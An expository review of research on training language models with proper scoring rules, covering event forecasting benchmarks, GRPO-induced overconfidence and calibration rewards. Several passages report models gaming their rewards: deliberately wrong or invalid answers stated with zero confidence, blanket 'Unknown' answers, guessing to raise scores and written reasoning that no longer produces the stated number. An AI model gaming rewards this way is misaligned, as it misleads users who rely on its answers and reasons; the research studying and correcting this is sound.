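The 2025 project trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score as the reward. The training set contained 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and, in the larger runs, another 100,000 that a language model had generated. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time. The market price at the same moment scored 0.151, so training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. The ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.062.

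Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting one share on each question and estimated a profit of $52 for their model and $39 for o1. A forecaster can profit even if it is less accurate than the market, because the bet depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls. The simulation assumed that every trade went through at the last quoted price plus one cent.

The reward also included points from an automated scorer, because on large, noisy sets of questions the model sometimes drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The scorer deducted points for such text and for missing explanations, and could add points for a good explanation. If these points do not depend on the stated probability, they do not change which probability earns the highest expected reward. But the explanation is then subject to the weaknesses of a grader's judgement, even where the probability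 is not.

*Future-as-Label* trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on far fewer questions (5,120). On 293 human-written Metaculus questions, training halved the model's ECE and improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored only 0.239, and a model of the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. On 500 automatically written questions, training improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198.

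The model's poor starting point explains part of this success. Answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693. The untrained model's log score on Metaculus was −0.721, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Training could therefore improve the scores a lot by reducing overconfidence. Learning how rarely the events in such questions happen would also help. If 23% of the answers were "yes", answering 23% every time would give a Brier score of about 0.18. The paper does not compare its model with a constant forecast like this, so we can't tell from its scores how much better the model became at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

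OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, answers questions that come without a list of options, such as who will become a country's next prime minister. It names an answer and states a probability *q* that the answer is right, and a second language model checks whether the name matches the true one. With *x* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is 2*qx* − *q*², the same as the ticket payoff that yields the Brier score. An honest report of a credence *p* therefore earns *p*² on average, so on a difficult question, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 more on average than no guess. After training on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on 40% of the questions. The developers then added one point for each correct answer. The extra point does not depend on *q*, so the honest probability remains the best report,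 but guesses on difficult questions now add more to the average score. On news from May to August 2025, the resulting model matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. The calibration also carried over to tests unrelated to forecasting.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) uses a different measure of success, closeness to market probabilities. After training, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters came closer to those probabilities than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. Closer agreement with the market doesn't establish greater accuracy, because the model may be repeating the market's errors.

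*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes how Mantic, a British forecasting startup, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Separate research agents summarized the evidence for each question. The model then used special tools to describe when the event might happen, which determined the probability that it would happen before the deadline. Mantic reports a rescaled log score, in which 0 corresponds to always saying 50% and 100 to perfect foresight. Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. Unlike *Future-as-Label*, the post includes a constant forecast of 18.8% for every question, which scored 22.3.

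Training added 3 points without the research and tools, compared with 7 with them, and the model trained without them never reached the starting level of the untrained model with research. Good evidence therefore contributed more than training did. Some test answers may also have leaked into training, because the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. News supplied with a training question from autumn 2025 could mention how an event in May had turned out. Mantic does not report checking for this.

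All of these results concern short-term, public questions. Horizons in *Future-as-Label* range from days to several weeks. The Polymarket test includes questions such as whether Southampton would win a football match and whether the temperature in London would fall within a given range. Training questions drawn from markets and newspapers also cover few events that nobody considered worth betting on or reporting, such as the failure of a routine software update. Mantic and Lightning Rod Labs have a commercial interest in the method. Most of the people behind the 2025 project and all those behind *Future-as-Label* work at Lightning Rod Labs. The company has released the data and trained model from *Future-as-Label*, so others can check that result.

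### Separating poor research from poor reporting

In Mantic's system and in *Future-as-Label*, the model is given its articles, so the reward does not train it to search. Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, trains one model to both search and forecast. The model searches a dated news archive, reads articles, runs calculations and then reports a probability for each possible answer. It forecasts the same question on several dates, with more of the archive available each time. Each forecast is scored against the final outcome, so the 1,028 training events supplied 3,965 forecasting tasks.

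A poor forecast from such a system can have two causes: the model may have missed the important articles, or it may have drawn the wrong number from the articles it read. Let *a* be the best possible forecast from everything in the archive on that date, *h* the best possible forecast from the articles the model actually read, and *q* its report. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, the expected shortfall against *a* splits exactly:

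$$\mathbb{E}[(a-q)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(a-h)^2]}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(h-q)^2]}_{\text{reporting gap}}.$$

The split works because *h* is the average of *a* over all the situations in which the model would have read the same articles. For example, suppose the full archive supports a probability of 10% in half of these situations and 50% in the other half, and the model has missed the one article that distinguishes them. The best forecast from its reading is 30%, but it reports 45%. The information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.15² = 0.0225, which add up to the full shortfall of 0.0625. Ye and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes, provided nothing leaks.

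Only the reporting gap concerns whether the stated number fits the articles the model has retrieved. A model that searches badly and reports 30% can still be honest. The reporting gap also includes honest errors, because it measures the distance from the stated number to the best inference from the articles, not to the model's credence. A model that misjudges the evidence, believes 45% and reports 45% has a reporting gap but has not misreported its belief.

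Training reduced AlphaBet's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 events from March to May 2026, and the answer it rated most likely was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. These questions can have several possible answers, so the Brier scale runs from 0 to 2. Giving all answers equal probability scores 0.771. The market crowd was still well ahead, and the probability it gave the actual outcome was about 1.5 times AlphaBet's and about 2.1 times the untrained model's, by geometric mean.

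To find out which gap had narrowed, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training, then gave each set to several models that could not search. The Brier scores were as follows.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
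| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model, including those from other companies, forecast slightly better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained system had therefore found evidence that was useful to other models as well as to itself. Better use of the same articles improved forecasts much more, by about 0.06, so roughly four-fifths of the total gain in this experiment came from better reporting. More than half of that improvement appeared even without any articles. In that case, the untrained model did worse than assigning equal probabilities, and the trained model did about as well as assigning them. Much of what it learned may be to avoid confident forecasts when it has little information.

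Training on several forecast dates per event also helped. A version trained on a single date per event reached 0.668, and it did worst by comparison on forecasts made more than two weeks before the event. But that version saw about a quarter as many different tasks, so variety alone might explain the difference. Giving the model a notebook to carry from one date to the next did not improve the scores, perhaps because no reward depended on how useful the notes later proved. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the test events, so they do not show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs. That variation matters for differences as small as those between the sets of articles.

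Ye and colleagues also applied OpenForecaster's training method to the same model. Its Brier score on these events got worse, from 0.731 to 0.765, though it improved on a second benchmark. The trained model made 8.3 calls to the search and reading tools per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. A model that has practised only on articles supplied to it may stop searching too soon when it has to find its own. A rival team ran this test, using a model and tools that the method was not designed for.

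### AI forecasters and skilled humans in late 2026

The best AI systems now roughly match skilled humans on short-term public questions. The newest evidence comes from a Metaculus tournament comparing AI systems with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The reported p-value of 0.935 for the 2026 result implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the result is compatible with a true lead of around 6 points for either side. Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

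In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public. It was the first AI win, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the cup's horizon is only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such successes to exhibition results.

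The claim of parity with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, rests on the benchmark ForecastBench. An earlier analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected parity for November 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It adjusts for question difficulty to compare them with systems that later answered different questions, and it says this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares improving systems with human predictions that have not been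 updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute's caveats support the objection. The institute plans a new round with human forecasters.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the systems receive the market price with the question. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than that price, and that none beat it by more than chance would explain among so many entrants. A system could therefore reach the superforecasters' level on these questions by repeating the market price.

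These standings provide little evidence about the value of training on resolved outcomes. The leading ForecastBench system, from the company Cassi, combines several models with a process for finding and filtering news. Mantic beat most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup before it had fine-tuned any model. The evidence for outcome-based training comes from the before-and-after comparisons, in which the models started well below the best systems.

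Ordinary forecasting questions also leave out much of what people want to know before a decision, such as how a policy would change crime rates if a government adopted it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions. Experts there still considered AI systems weaker than top superforecasters. Conditional questions are also harder to use for training, because if the government never adopts the policy, a forecast of its effects has no outcome to be scored against.

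## How the training algorithm and the choice of score change what is learned

Under a proper score, the honest report earns the highest score on average, but training produces honest reports only if the algorithm maximises that average. GRPO, which was used to train most of the forecasting models described so far, does not quite do this in its standard form. As a result, a model that should report 70% can learn to report 99%.

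### What GRPO's division does to the target

Standard GRPO draws *n* outputs for a question and computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s+e}.$$

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward of output *i*, *R̄* is the group's mean reward, *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *e* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage replaces *R* − *b* in the policy-gradient formula.

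Subtracting the mean reward doesn't change the direction of the average update. It shrinks the update to (*n* − 1)/*n* of its full size, or three quarters with four outputs, because each output's own reward is part of the mean.

The division is different, because a single outcome determines every reward in the group. If outcome *k* occurs, the rewards have some spread *s*ₖ, and the division multiplies the whole update by 1/(*s*ₖ + *e*). Outcomes with a large spread therefore count for less. Let *p*ₖ be the right probability of outcome *k*, given what the model has read. Averaged over outcomes, and for large groups, the update points where an undivided one would point if the probability of outcome *k* were

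$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k/(s_k+e)}{\sum_j p_j/(s_j+e)}.$$

Training now favours this report. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the rewards have a spread of 0.1 if it happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. With *e* close to zero, the two weights are 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the target moves from 70% to 7/8.5, or about 82%. Scoring successes twice as often as failures would have the same effect.

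Such spreads are normal. Under the tangent construction for proper scores, a small change in a report near *m* changes the reward in proportion to 1 − *m* if the event happens and to *m* if it doesn't. If the sampled reports cluster around two thirds, the spreads are therefore in the ratio 1 to 2, as in the example. For yes-or-no events, putting the general ratio, 1 − *m* to *m*, into the formula makes the odds of the target equal to the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current reports. With true odds of 7 to 3 and current odds of 2 to 1, the target has odds of 14 to 3, which is 82%. Once the reports reach 82%, the target becomes 92%, and once they reach 92%, it becomes 96%. Unless the true probability is 50%, the target keeps moving until the reports reach the most extreme value allowed. This rule holds for every smooth strictly proper score, as long as the reports lie close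 together and *e* is negligible, so switching from the log score to the Brier score doesn't help.

GRPO was developed for training on mathematics problems, where the division matters less. The same answer to a problem is right every time, so the division changes how much each problem counts relative to the others, but not which answer gets the highest reward.

### Evidence from trained models

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived the two-outcome version of this result and tested it, first on artificial data. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes". A minimal model learned to choose a probability between 1% and 99% for each category, with the log score as its reward. With the division, the model gave 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category with a rate below it. Its ECE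 was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. An error of this size is expected if the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because those above one half then average 75%, which is 24 points below 99%.

Both versions put the forecast on the right side of 50% for 75% of the questions, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have noticed no difference between them.

The second experiment used results from real gene-perturbation experiments. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with division by the spread and 0.036 without it, and accuracy was again almost equal (67% and 68%). PPO and RLOO, two related algorithms that never divide by the spread, reached 0.038 and 0.040. All of these runs also clipped individual updates to limit their size, which is another departure from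 the pure policy gradient, but clipping did not bias the forecasts.

The comparison somewhat overstates the practical danger. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated standard GRPO at the training step where the other methods did best on validation questions, to see where it ended up. Its own validation reward had begun to fall much earlier, so a developer who watched that reward would have stopped sooner and had a less overconfident model.

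With more than two outcomes, the division can distort forecasts in other ways. Ye and colleagues prove that it leaves the target unchanged only if the rewards have the same spread under every outcome. If more likely outcomes have smaller spreads, forecasts become too confident. Otherwise, the target can become flatter or give the wrong answer the highest probability. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, with spreads of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The target then becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, which wrongly makes the second candidate the favourite.

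Their proof assumes very large groups in which every run has read the same articles. AlphaBet's groups contained 16 runs that searched separately, so the controlled comparison by Ye and colleagues is better evidence of what happens in practice. It trained the same base model with and without the division, under each of two rewards. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 2, and the untrained model scored 0.731.

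| Reward in training | Brier score with the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training. Under the Brier reward, about half of the gap between the versions with and without the division comes from unusable answers, which receive the worst possible score. There were 121 among 3,188 forecasts with the division and 3 without it. Under the log reward, unusable answers were equally rare in both versions, so nearly the whole gap comes from the probabilities. The versions did not differ significantly in how often the top-rated answer was right, and in these runs the distortion took the form of overconfidence.

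The remedy only requires leaving out one operation, as *Future-as-Label*, OpenForecaster and AlphaBet all did. The danger is in applying a standard implementation to uncertain events without checking calibration.

### Five proper scores compared

Even when the training algorithm faithfully optimizes the score, training with two different strictly proper scores can produce different forecasters, because no real model reaches the best report on every question. Limited training reduces some errors more than others, and the choice of score affects which errors shrink most.

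In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with each of five scores in turn, keeping the data, the number of steps and all other settings the same. They used GRPO without the division. The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with horizons of 7 to 90 days.

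Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they tried two that put uneven weights on the tickets in the betting construction. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low prices, with a peak at 12.5%. Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight around 50%, with less than 1% below 20% or above 80%. The table shows the results on the test questions. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

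| Score used in training | Log score | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | **−0.513** | 0.1653 | **0.043** | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | **0.1648** | 0.057 | **0.751** | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained model) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

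All five trained models had a significantly better Brier score than the untrained one. They also learned more than how often such events happen, because they scored better than a model that always answered 28.5%, the actual frequency in the test set, which would have had a Brier score of about 0.204.

The log-trained model did best on the log score and calibration, and the Brier-trained model did best on the Brier score and AUC. These margins are too small to conclude that training on a score gives the best result on that score. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of the two scores, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the average AUC was identical. Models trained with the same score differed by up to 0.005, which is more than the gap between the first four rows of the table. The log-trained models were still better calibrated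 on average, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, although one of the three did no better than the Brier-trained ones.

Beta(8,8) is the clearest case of a strictly proper score that trained poorly. The model trained with it was hardly better calibrated than the untrained one, even though it wrote the longest answers. The likely explanation is that Beta(8,8) puts little weight on low probabilities, and most events in this dataset were improbable. A model loses almost nothing by reporting 5% when it should report 20%. The honest report still has the best expected score, but the difference is probably too small to guide training.

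#### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement in the Brier score into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the variation that doesn't. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier score.

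| Score used in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Less bias accounts for the largest share of the improvement under every score except Beta(8,8), where information contributes about as much. The models also gave low probabilities much more often after training. Much of what they learned, then, is probably that most of the events people ask about do not happen, which is useful but doesn't help much in judging any particular event.

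The log-trained and Brier-trained models had almost the same Brier score, but the log-trained model's forecasts were less noisy and the Brier-trained model's contained more information about the outcome. When the researchers repeated the training, this difference reappeared but the ranking by Brier score did not. The difference could matter for the choice of score, because averaging or taking the median of several forecasts removes noise but cannot add information. Someone who acts on a single answer might therefore prefer the log score, while the Brier score might suit someone who can collect five. When the researchers took the median of five forecasts, the Brier-trained model improved from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

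These results come from one base model, one dataset and, for three of the five scores, one training run. The Brier-trained model also wrote more than twice as much as the log-trained one, so its extra information may come from longer reasoning rather than directly from the shape of the score. The researchers did not tune the settings for each score, and a different learning rate might have helped Beta(8,8).

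### Penalties, floors and unusable answers

Developers often add a penalty for straying from the starting model, which helps to keep the text readable. Turtel and colleagues left it out of the five-score comparison because it turns the objective into a compromise between a good forecast and closeness to the starting model. The exponential formula in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy gives the size of the effect. Suppose the starting model's reports on the drug trial, which has a 30% chance of success, average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Under the Brier score, a penalty coefficient of 0.02 would leave the average report at 40%, 0.005 would leave it at 34%, and 0.001 at 31%. Bereket and Leskovec used 0.001 and still obtained well-calibrated models. A small penalty is therefore tolerable, but a large one preserves part of the original miscalibration however long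 training lasts. The penalty also has more effect if the starting model nearly always gives the same number.

The way developers limit the log score's infinite losses also matters. In their runs with the log score, Ye and colleagues replaced the probability of the actual outcome with 0.1% whenever it was lower. They show that this makes the score improper. If the event happens, the loss stops growing once the reported probability falls below 0.1%, but if it doesn't happen, the score keeps improving as the report approaches zero. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting zero whenever its credence is below about 0.27%. The expected gain is tiny, but it affects questions about rare disasters, where the difference between 0.2% and zero may decide whether anyone takes precautions.

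Turtel and colleagues instead clipped the report itself to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it. All reports below 0.1% then earn the same score, so a forecaster has no reason to be precise there but gains nothing by exaggerating.

A training reward must also assign some value to answers that contain no readable probability. If that value is too high, the model can avoid hard questions by giving unreadable answers. With a penalty of only 0.2 under the Brier score, an unreadable answer would have a better expected score than an honest forecast for any credence between about 28% and 72%. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by penalizing an unreadable answer at least as heavily as the worst valid forecast. Ye and colleagues added separate deductions for faulty formatting and invalid tool names. They prove that these deductions do not change the best achievable forecasts, provided the model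 can produce those forecasts in the required format. The deductions can still affect the course of training, since an update that fixes the formatting may not improve the forecast.

### One noisy outcome per question

Even an undistorted reward contains a lot of chance. Some uncertainty would remain even if a forecaster had all the evidence, as in Levy's example of a die roll, and most questions resolve only once. In their 2025 project on Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues named noisy outcomes as one difficulty of applying reinforcement learning to forecasting.

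If developers could score reports against an event's true rate instead of its outcome, this noise would disappear. With a true rate of 70%, the honest report would beat a report of 80% by 0.01 under the Brier score on every question, not only on average.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, applied this idea to American football, training a model to estimate a team's chance of winning at a given point in a game. Training on the Brier score against the game's actual result failed, which they attribute partly to the noise in single results. They replaced the result with a win rate estimated from past games in a similar state. With this reward, a model with 7 billion parameters matched the betting market's calibration when it stated the probability without written reasoning. It was also better calibrated than a leading general model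 not trained for the task.

Noise alone does not explain the failure, because random noise slows learning but leaves the average update correct. *Future-as-Label* and AlphaBet improved by training on single outcomes, and Bereket and Leskovec's artificial model reached near-perfect calibration with one random draw per question. Football has an added difficulty because all the plays in a game share one final result, so a thousand plays from ten games supply only ten independent outcomes.

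A reward based on the empirical rate also has a drawback, because it favours the average for similar cases even when the model knows something about the particular case. Suppose that drugs with a certain record succeed 30% of the time, but the model has noticed a flaw in this trial's design and puts its chance at 10%. The best report is 10% if it is scored against the trial's result but 30% if it is scored against the historical rate, so training on the historical rate would teach the model to ignore the flaw. Any systematic error in the estimated rate would also enter the forecasts, as a biased grader's errors would.

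The football results are consistent with such a ceiling. The trained model's Brier score was no better than that of either the untrained general model or a simple statistical estimator given the same inputs. The betting market did slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attributed to live information about the game. For events such as elections or mergers, developers would also struggle to find enough similar cases to estimate a rate.

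The policy gradient adds a second kind of noise because it learns from a handful of sampled reports. A model that outputs its probability as a number, without writing text first, can avoid this noise because training can adjust the number directly to improve the score. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Narrow Decision Models* for a system that sorts legal documents, and note that it has the same optimum as the policy gradient without the variance from sampling. The method doesn't remove the randomness of the outcomes, and it gives up the written reasoning.

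### Damage to the written reasoning

Over many questions, training on outcomes should favour sound reasoning, because the update applies to every word of an answer, but only to the extent that the final number depends on that reasoning. If the model can produce a good number regardless of what it has written, the reward does nothing to keep the reasoning sound.

Singh and colleagues found that ordinary training corrupted their model's reasoning, which they name as the other cause of its failure. To address this, they used a gradient mask. The model still writes out its reasoning, but the mask excludes those words from the update, so training adjusts only the forecast. After training with the mask, the forecast still followed from the reasoning.

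There are milder signs of the same problem elsewhere. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their calibrated models may not have reasoned rigorously about uncertainty. In the five-score comparison, average answer length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens, although no reward depended on length or explanation quality. An accurate probability is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons produced it. This matters to users who read those reasons to decide whether to trust the probability.

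The mask protects the reasoning but also prevents training from improving it. This may suit football, where the model receives the few relevant facts with the question. It suits research tasks less well. Part of AlphaBet's improvement came from finding more useful articles, which the model could not have learned to do with a mask over everything except the final probability.

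## Scoring a model's confidence in its own answers

A model can also forecast whether its own answer is correct. It gives an answer with a confidence *q*, and *x* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The same proper scores apply, but developers can resolve the event immediately with an answer key. They can therefore train on existing collections of trivia and mathematics problems without needing a news archive or waiting for outcomes.

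As with a fallible resolver, the model forecasts the recorded verdict rather than whether its answer is actually correct. Some of the experiments below grade answers by comparing text strings, so "United States" may be marked wrong if the answer key has "USA".

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam on which students gain by bluffing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, so guessing has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know".

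Suppose a test gives one point for each correct answer and none for anything else, and two models can each reliably answer 60 of its 100 questions. On the remaining 40, the first model answers "I don't know" and the second guesses, getting 4 right and 36 wrong. The second model scores 64 and the first scores 60. Using this score as a training reward also favors guessing. When a training algorithm compares several outputs for one question, "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess, and it scores lower whenever a guess is right.

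Some ignorance is unavoidable because many facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty in these cases. Kalai and colleagues think special hallucination tests won't be enough while the main leaderboards reward guessing, and they want the scoring on those leaderboards changed.

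A penalty for wrong answers would remove the incentive for wild guesses. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and "I don't know" earns zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model's credence exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. This penalty sets only one threshold, whereas a Brier or log score for the stated confidence covers every threshold.

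### Paying for correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two aims in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is one point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

$$R=x-(q-x)^2.$$

If the chosen answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

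$$p-\big[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the best confidence is *q* = *p*, which leaves an expected reward of *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model should give its likeliest answer and state its credence in it. A model with credences of 60% and 30% in two candidate answers expects 0.36 from the first and 0.09 from the second. (Because *x* is either 0 or 1, the reward equals 2*qx* − *q*², the score with which OpenForecaster's developers began.)

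The result depends on both parts of the reward. The table gives the expected reward when the model states its confidence honestly.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

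With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. This was not possible with the forecasting questions in earlier sections, because the forecaster did not choose the event. When Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a model that had already learned to answer well, its accuracy fell to 0%, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero.

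Adding a point for correctness removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose under the Brier score, but not under the log score. With the log score, an honest answer that has a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores zero. The deliberate error scores better until the likeliest answer has about a 65% chance of being right. In general, the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence. That excess is at most 1 under the Brier score, but under the log score it grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no finite reward removes the problem completely. In practice a larger reward may be enough. With 5 points for a correct answer, deliberate error scores better only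 if the best answer has less than about a 2% chance of being right.

The danger appeared in an artificial task, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of zero. Under the log version of the reward it did so almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% under the Brier version. This did not happen on real questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two separate paragraphs. There the log version reached an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than the Brier version. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The instructions probably mattered too, because a policy gradient can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces, and the instructions for the artificial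 task described the option of giving an invalid answer.

### What the combined reward achieved

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of them, the experimenters removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so that the model would see questions it could not answer with certainty. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, following Turtel and colleagues' forecasting project. The HotpotQA test questions came with both paragraphs. The experimenters also tested whether the calibration carried over to six other sets of factual, mathematical and commonsense questions.

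| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward stated a confidence between 90% and 100% for nearly every answer. A model with 63% accuracy that always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.37. The trained model's AUC was 0.50, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR raised the AUC to 0.69 with almost no loss of accuracy.

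Damani and colleagues also conclude that ordinary training harms calibration, but their evidence is weaker. The untrained model was already badly overconfident, and its ECE on HotpotQA improved under the right-or-wrong reward because its accuracy rose closer to its stated confidence. On the other tests, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. When they repeated the experiment with two other models, it rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B and did not change for OLMo-2-7B. The right-or-wrong reward ignores the stated confidence, so it does not correct existing overconfidence, whether or not it adds more.

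All three models improved with RLCR, but by different amounts. Qwen3-8B, the newest, still had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.36 under the right-or-wrong reward. On mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.26 to 0.10. Using a second model to estimate confidence worked equally well on these problems and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it requires training and running two models instead of one.

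Rewarding a model for calibration works much better than asking it to reflect on its uncertainty. The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward had an ECE of 0.34 when its prompt asked for an analysis of possible mistakes. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 without such an analysis and 0.03 with one.

When a model answered the same question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence gave better accuracy than a simple majority vote. If only one answer can be right, the confidences for the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The totals roughly met this limit on HotpotQA but exceeded it on less familiar questions.

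### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to fix the answer before training the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a trivia question, then rates its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. Training updates the model only on the words of this rating. The log score is then safe, because nothing the model learns from it can change the answer. Like *Future-as-Label*, *Rewarding Doubt* clips the confidence just short of 0 and 1.

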